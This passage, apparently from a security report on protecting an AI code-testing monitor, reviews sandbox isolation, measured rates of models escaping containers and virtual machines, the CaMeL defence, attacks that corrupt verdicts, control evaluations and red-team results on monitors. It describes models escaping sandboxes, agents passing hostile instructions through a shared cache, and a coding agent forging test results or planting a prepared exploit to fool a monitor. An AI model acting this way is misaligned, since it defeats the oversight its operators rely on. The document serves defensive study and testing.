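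Updates vary even more. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B came with a Firecracker release that nobody had changed for 399 days. They also warn against treating a lack of published vulnerabilities as strong evidence of security. The engine behind microsandbox has none, but it also lacks an automated testing programme for such flaws, and no academic study has examined it.

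Start-up time is now a poor reason to accept a shared kernel. Containers used to have the advantage because they don't have to load a kernel, but Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that it could start a virtual machine in about 125 milliseconds. Each of the company's ten machines performs 1,000 checks a day, so that delay would add up to about two minutes a day on each machine. Copying the repository and building the program will usually take far longer than starting the virtual machine.

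A better reason not to use a microVM is that some rented machines are themselves virtual machines and can't run others inside them. Willison ran into this when he had Claude try out a microVM product in Anthropic's hosted coding environment. On such machines, gVisor is a reasonable second choice, although it can slow down programs that make many system calls.

### How often models escape

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured how well models break out of containers. They built 18 tasks and added one known weakness to each. They put a model in a container, told it to escape, and hid a file outside the container that the model could read only if it succeeded. The container ran in a virtual machine, so an escape didn't endanger the researchers' systems.

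Each model had five attempts at every task. The first group could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a later group 100 million.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
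| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The last four percentages are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming each model made all 90 attempts. They also give two figures for Opus 4.5, 49% in their main results and 56% in a later comparison. No model in the first group solved a task at the two highest difficulty levels. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

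These rates show that a capable model will probably find and use a known weakness if the operator has left one. They don't predict how often a model would escape from a well-maintained container, because the researchers had put a weakness in each container they tested. The easiest tasks involved configuration mistakes that developers really make, and many of the first group's attempts cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

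In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had broken it while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues reasonably count these as failed escapes, since a crash would attract attention and end the agent's work. But a monitor sees a test that didn't finish. If it fails open, approving the change anyway, an attempt that only crashes the sandbox could still get the change merged.

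Virtual machines were outside that study, but a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits tried one in August 2026. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how he asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. He counts three escapes:

1. The model attacked a known flaw in the host's kernel. This crashed the host without giving the model control of it.
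2. After he updated the kernel, the model got out through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed, but whose fixes hadn't reached his version of Linux.
3. After he rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the model worked for about 12 hours and got out with a combination that included three previously unknown flaws.

The model also crashed the host from inside Firecracker, but it didn't escape. The researcher thinks it might have done so with more time.

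One person ran this experiment on one computer, with an older version of Linux and some of the processor's protections switched off. The model also started outside the virtual machine, though he says he could check the final attack for cheating. Even so, the third escape is strong evidence that a capable model can sometimes defeat an ordinary virtual machine with the latest updates.

The code in a test has fewer opportunities than that model had. A repository normally contains fixed programs, which can't spend 12 hours trying new ideas, and a time limit of a few minutes would stop them anyway. But a coding agent could develop an attack beforehand on its own machine and include the finished version in its work. It would need to know what software the monitor uses, so the company should withhold those details from it. The company should also install updates quickly, use a microVM, and keep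 anything valuable off the host.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't protect the monitor's language model, because the model reads the test's output. The company can contain the model too, by assuming that hostile text will control any model that reads it and giving that model no power to act.

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It has two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that connects them. The planning model sees the user's request and a list of tools, but nothing from an untrusted source. It writes a plan, a short program that sets which tools to call and in what order, and the interpreter runs it. The reading model sees the untrusted text but has no tools, and it can only return a value of the type the plan specifies.

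For the company's monitor, the plan might have these steps:

1. Run the tests.
2. Ask the reading model whether the log shows any loss of data, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear".
3. Hold the change if the answer is "yes" or "unclear".
4. Otherwise, send the test replies to the deciding program.

The planning model writes every step before anyone opens the log. An instruction in the log to publish a password has no effect, because none of those steps publishes anything. Five questions with three possible answers each allow 3⁵ = 243 sets of answers, and every set leads only to steps that were already written.

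A plan with fixed steps is still vulnerable if hostile text can supply the details. If the plan sends an email to an address found in a document, whoever wrote the document chooses the recipient. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies, so it can refuse to send a private file to an address from a stranger's document. These labels are a form of the capabilities that Hardy recommended.

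CaMeL's security guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, and it causes only a modest loss in performance. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with the guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL trusts the user's request and that using two models makes it slower and more expensive. The first objection is less serious for a monitor, because the company writes the request, but it would become serious if the company pasted the coding agent's description of the change into that request. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies require a person's approval too often, people may start approving everything.

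A fixed plan also limits a testing monitor more than most agents, because much of the monitor's value comes from following up surprises. The planning model can't react to a strange error message it never sees. The company could let a third model investigate freely inside the disposable machine and return only a few fixed fields. Hostile text could still mislead the investigation, but it couldn't reach any tool outside the machine.

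### A false answer in the right format

Suppose a log shows that a test lost 312 customer records, but also contains a sentence claiming that the losses were part of the test. The reading model accepts this claim, so when the plan calls for a check for data loss, the model returns "no". That is one of the three permitted answers, so the interpreter continues.

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL doesn't try to prevent attacks that change only the content of an answer, such as one that makes an email summary misleading. That gap is tolerable for an assistant that handles payments, but a monitor's main product is its answer. CaMeL can therefore protect a monitor from takeover and still leave its verdict open to corruption.

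The deciding program can limit the damage by using the reading model's answer only as a reason to reject. Let T be true if the replies match the right answers outside the test machine, and M be true if the reading model finds nothing wrong. The change passes only if

T ∧ M

is true. Hostile text can make M true, but it can't make T true. At worst, the company gets the verdict it would have had without a reading model, and it loses that model's help only with faults that the tests miss. A design that lets the model excuse a failed test, perhaps because the log explains the failure convincingly, gives up this protection.

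### CodeRabbit's sandbox after the breach

In January 2025, the AI reviewer CodeRabbit's linter ran hostile code on a production server. The company described its protections that September in *Our security posture* (2025). The document includes no results from outside testing, although CodeRabbit says that it employs independent testers.

CodeRabbit runs each review in its own sandbox, with a copy of the code and one short-lived token for that repository. CodeRabbit says the sandbox contains no other secrets and can't reach the company's internal network. These measures, together with the automatic checks CodeRabbit added after the breach, would have contained most of the damage from the RuboCop attack.

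Measured against the four requirements, the design keeps almost all secrets out of the sandbox but can still let data out. Tools in the sandbox can connect to the internet "when required", and CodeRabbit doesn't explain who decides that. Code that takes over a review could send out the repository and its token. For many customers, private source code is the most valuable thing they have. CodeRabbit acknowledges this in the same post that claims an attacker would find "nothing of value" in the sandbox.

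This exposure may add little risk from a customer's own coding agent, which can already read the repository. It matters more if a stranger's change or a poisoned library runs during the review. CodeRabbit also keeps a cache and an index of each customer's code, encrypted with a separate key, unless the customer opts out. Encryption protects the contents from other customers, but one review might still influence the next one for the same customer.

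### Whether sandboxing can contain capable agents

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed this question on 30 September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

The argument for sandboxing is that the sandboxes that failed were poor ones. Green reports that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it did not fix a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected ordinary users to configure sandboxes badly but was surprised that the leading laboratories did too. The TechRadar article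 argues that proper configuration would have changed the outcome, though its author runs Coder, a company that sells development environments.

If they're right, the remedies are familiar ones, such as separating the machines, removing shared services and installing updates. The Firecracker results give this view some support, since the model that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine failed to escape from a more restrictive one.

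One argument against relying on isolation is that an agent with no connections is rarely useful. Green, quoted by Willison, points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes and still influenced one another by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. He calls text that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the text on, "the two halves of a worm". Personal assistants exchange text through email, chat and shared documents, so the same thing could happen among them without any agent leaving its sandbox. Green says OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread such text, but that nobody has yet seen it spread outside tests.

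The text travels through channels that the operator deliberately opened, so this argument holds even with better isolation. For general-purpose agents, Green's point seems decisive against relying on sandboxes alone.

A testing monitor is easier to protect because the code under test doesn't need email, chat or, usually, a network, and its results can fit into a few hundred short replies. The remaining route for a worm is through the log to the model that reads it, and then to whoever reads that model's comments. If the company returns those comments to the coding agent to fix its work, hostile text can travel from one agent to another inside an ordinary review. The company can mostly prevent this by returning only the names of the failed tests, but the agent then gets less help finding its mistakes.

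## How a monitor's tooling is tested by attacking teams

The company can test its monitor with a *control evaluation*, in which one team plays a hostile monitored agent and tries to get harmful work past safeguards run by another team. If 50 of the attackers' 1,000 harmful changes get through, the estimated miss rate is 5%. If real agents attack about as well as the team did and submit ten harmful changes a day, the company should expect one to get through about every two days.

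The attacker can be a model or a person. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude. His task was to work out how to start a "rogue AI deployment" (AI agents running outside the company's control) without getting caught.

Many tests of monitors let attackers write hostile code or text but forbid attacks on the monitor's own tools, which can make the monitor seem much more reliable than it is. Suppose 5% of harmful changes get past the monitor when attackers may only disguise them, but forging a test result would work 40% of the time. A capable agent would forge the result, so the real figure would be at least 40%. The company might also spend money on a better judging model when the fault is in its test harness.

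A narrow test is still useful because it is easy to repeat and shows how well the model judges evidence that nobody has tampered with. The company should report the result as a measure of that ability alone, and run a second test in which the attacking team may also target the tools.

### What a test has to declare

Five choices largely determine what a success rate means.

| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version | What the narrow version can miss |
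|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What an ordinary agent sees | The monitor's code, prompts and software versions | Attacks that depend on those details |
| Components | The submitted code and text | Also file parsers, build tools, harness, sandbox and stored results | Most verdict corruption and takeover |
| Attempts | One per item | Hundreds | Attacks that rarely work |
| Adaptation | The team fixes its attacks beforehand | The team revises them after each result | Weaknesses found by trial and error |
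| Persistence | Testers reset everything after each episode | Leftovers stay | Contamination of later verdicts |

The test should probably give the attacker many attempts and regular feedback, because the company's coding agents submit thousands of changes a day and learn which ones the monitor rejected. A test that allows one attempt with a fixed attack simulates a much weaker opponent. An automated attacker such as BenchJack makes repeated rounds practical. If anything from the test may remain afterward, the company should run it on a separate copy of its system.

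The operator should also declare any weakness that the testers planted. For example, the sandbox escape rates that Marchand and colleagues measured apply to containers with a known flaw.

### Five measures instead of one score

Evasion, verdict corruption and takeover need separate counts, and so do unfinished checks and false alarms.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Harmful items that an intact check passed | Harmful items |
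| Verdict corruption | Verdicts that changed because the artifact interfered with the check | All attack episodes |
| Takeover | Episodes in which the monitor or its machine did something the attacker chose | All attack episodes |
| Unfinished checks | Episodes without a verdict, and how many of those items went ahead | All episodes |
| False alarms | Harmless items that the monitor flagged or blocked | Harmless items |

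Testers can identify corruption by repeating the check with the interfering part removed, much as Nakibly and Babo replayed their GitHub cases without the hidden text. They need records from outside the test machine to identify takeover. One episode can involve both, so adding the two rates together could count the same episode twice.

A combined score can hide the most serious result. Here are two invented monitors, each facing 1,000 attacks that had at most one of these outcomes:

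| Result | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 60 | 30 |
| Verdict corruption | 0 | 9 |
| Takeover | 0 | 1 |
| Combined score (attacks stopped) | 94% | 96% |

Monitor B has the better score, but its one takeover could do more damage than all 60 of Monitor A's misses if the attacker reached a token for every repository.

The table doesn't prove that Monitor A is safer from takeover. At 95% confidence, one success in 1,000 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, and Monitor A's zero successes are compatible with much of that range. The company learns more by tracing how the takeover happened and which boundary failed than by comparing the two rates.

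False alarms matter because a monitor can catch every attack by flagging everything. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) therefore fixes the false-alarm rate first. Its monitor scores each record of an agent's work from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. Catch rates at that threshold can then be compared. In service, a 5% rate would be far too high for the company, because its 10,000 checks a day would produce about 500 false alarms, or 83 hours of review at 10 minutes each.

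A low false-alarm rate must also be measured on enough harmless examples to be reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of whether coding agents obey injected instructions, reports no false alarms for any model in any run, but it contains only ten harmless samples. If those count as ten independent trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. Running more models on the same ten samples wouldn't narrow that range for any one model.

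### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code has an auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks each action the agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this mode that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The test had 72 scenarios in which text from an outside source was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as send out private data. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

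Zero successes doesn't mean a zero success rate. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the n attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.42%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same hostile text against the same model, so a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is ten times as high, at about 4.2%.

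The truth probably lies between these. Let ρ measure how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A standard correction for repeated measurements gives an effective number of attempts of

720 / (1 + 9ρ).

| Similarity of repeated runs (ρ) | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

A result of all zeros gives no way to estimate ρ, because every scenario has the same outcome.

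The difference matters when attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 0.42%, and a nearly 99% chance if it is 4.2%. Both success rates are the highest consistent with the test results, and the real rates may be far lower.

Neither bound covers attacks outside the set. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that matter, but a real attacker looks for one that works. The attacks also weren't adapted to auto mode, since they were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios.

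The test also provides little evidence that auto mode itself stopped anything. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if three models faced 720 each. Auto mode can't improve much on that, so most of the protection comes from the models' own resistance. A safeguard's effect is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. However, both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

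The same article reports harder tests of auto mode's classifier, which judges actions. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers approved 86% of them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Because failure rates ranged from 0% to 11% across the article's tests, a company choosing a monitor should look for the test closest to its own use, even if another test had a better result.

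Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published the result in its own product announcement. The result still deserves consideration because the scenarios were held out and Anthropic states several of the limits. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists prompt injection. He still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

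### An earlier baseline from October 2025

Public benchmarks allow comparisons that don't depend on one vendor's announcement. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 language models by simulating a single moment in an imaginary agent's work. They put an attack into the text the model would read, ran the model once, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely its output matched what the attacker wanted.

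Researchers collected attacks through an online game. Players produced 194,331 different attacks on ten imaginary applications, and 10,935 of them succeeded. The researchers ran the successful ones again on seven models and kept the best 210. Each application had three levels of defence, and they tried 21 attacks five times each at every level, for 3,150 trials per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average result of its trials.

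Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning on, had the best scores. Reasoning made most models safer. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same family, which supports the earlier finding that a cheap model doesn't necessarily obey injected instructions. All these models are now old, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a buying guide.

The 210 best attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released to the public. They withheld the strongest attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. A company that tests its monitor with the public set will therefore probably get a flattering result, which isn't comparable with the published scores.

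Bazinska and colleagues calculated the published margins of error by resampling the five repeats of each attack. The margins therefore show how much a score might change if someone ran the same attacks again, but not how much it might change with 210 different attacks. The researchers also checked other selections of attacks and found that the ranking held up fairly well, although the quality of the attacks affected it most.

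The average also combines different failures, including leaked data, unwanted tool calls and altered answers. When the researchers separated the tasks by type, their ranking of the models changed. The results for attacks hidden in documents and files are the most relevant to an operator of a testing monitor.

### Attacks that ask for a slightly wrong answer

In many injection tests, the hostile text contains an instruction to do something unrelated to the task, such as visit a strange website. An attacker targeting a monitor may only want it to answer "pass" instead of "fail", which is an ordinary answer in the right format.

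*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack *near-target prompt injection*. Its example is an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from some notes. A conventional attack tells the assistant to print an unrelated word, while a near-target attack tells it to move the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m.

NTBench, an October 2026 benchmark, has two kinds of near target: incorrect answers and harmful ones, such as an accurate announcement that also reveals a private phone number. A language model generated the attacks from a correct answer to each task. The researchers fixed the attacks in advance, used the same ones on seven models, and allowed three per task. They didn't count an attack as successful if the model made the same mistake without it.

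The table shows the percentage of language tasks on which at least one of the three attacks succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated target | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
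| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |

Meta-SecAlign was trained to resist prompt injection but still produced the attacker's wrong answer on more than a third of the tasks. The task closest to a code monitor's work was predicting the next line of a program. On that task, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated instruction but wrote the attacker's incorrect line in 56.6% of cases.

This is a serious warning for monitors, because a test that uses only unrelated targets mostly measures resistance to takeover, and a model could do very well on it while still giving false verdicts. But none of the tasks asked a model to judge another agent's work, so the gap may be larger or smaller for monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with reasoning off, which may have made it easier to fool, given what Bazinska and colleagues found.

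Some of the measurements are rough. Human reviewers judged 91.3% of the supposedly incorrect targets for language tasks to be incorrect, and the model that judged success agreed with people on 91–93% of a sample. Neither error rate could explain a rise from 0.4% to 33%. The comparison is weaker for agents that use tools, because Gong and colleagues usually counted a near-target attack as successful when the agent requested the wrong action, but judged the unrelated attacks by what had changed in the environment.

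NTBench also gives some evidence that repeated attempts are not independent. A single incorrect-answer attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 15.9% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once on about 40% of tasks, but the measured figure was 33.0%. Successes were concentrated on the easier tasks, even though each attempt used a different instruction. Repeating identical text, as Trajectory Labs did, probably gives even less new information each time.

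### When only the company can read the results

A company's own monitoring system is harder for outsiders to assess than a public benchmark. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (October 2026) reported for METR and Redwood Research that they had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

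For three weeks, the two reviewers had unusually good access to OpenAI's system, including its code, the monitors' prompts and interviews with about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and a short public summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't say independently what it had removed. They expect future reviews to be more transparent. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said full public transparency was never the pilot's purpose.

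There are good reasons for secrecy here. A detailed report could help an attacker, and AI companies worry that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI received the full findings, so it could use them to improve its safeguards even if nobody else reads them. But outsiders can't use the summary to calculate a success rate, compare that rate with another company's, or judge how serious the flaws were. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it. By October, the monitor in use could have improved considerably or developed new flaws.

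The most important omission is a check on whether the repairs worked. Apollo ran such a check with Anthropic after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode, using a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could fairly have described the weaknesses as "patched", but readers would not have learned from that word that about half of the earlier misses remained.

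Evaluators have published under restrictions before and told readers more about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust what was published, even though they can't see what was removed.

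A company could publish a lot about the test without helping attackers. It could give the dates, the five choices that defined the test, and the number of attempts and successes under each measure. It could also say whether someone outside the company had repeated the attacks after the repairs, and let the evaluators say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. It might need to round small counts that would point to a particular flaw.
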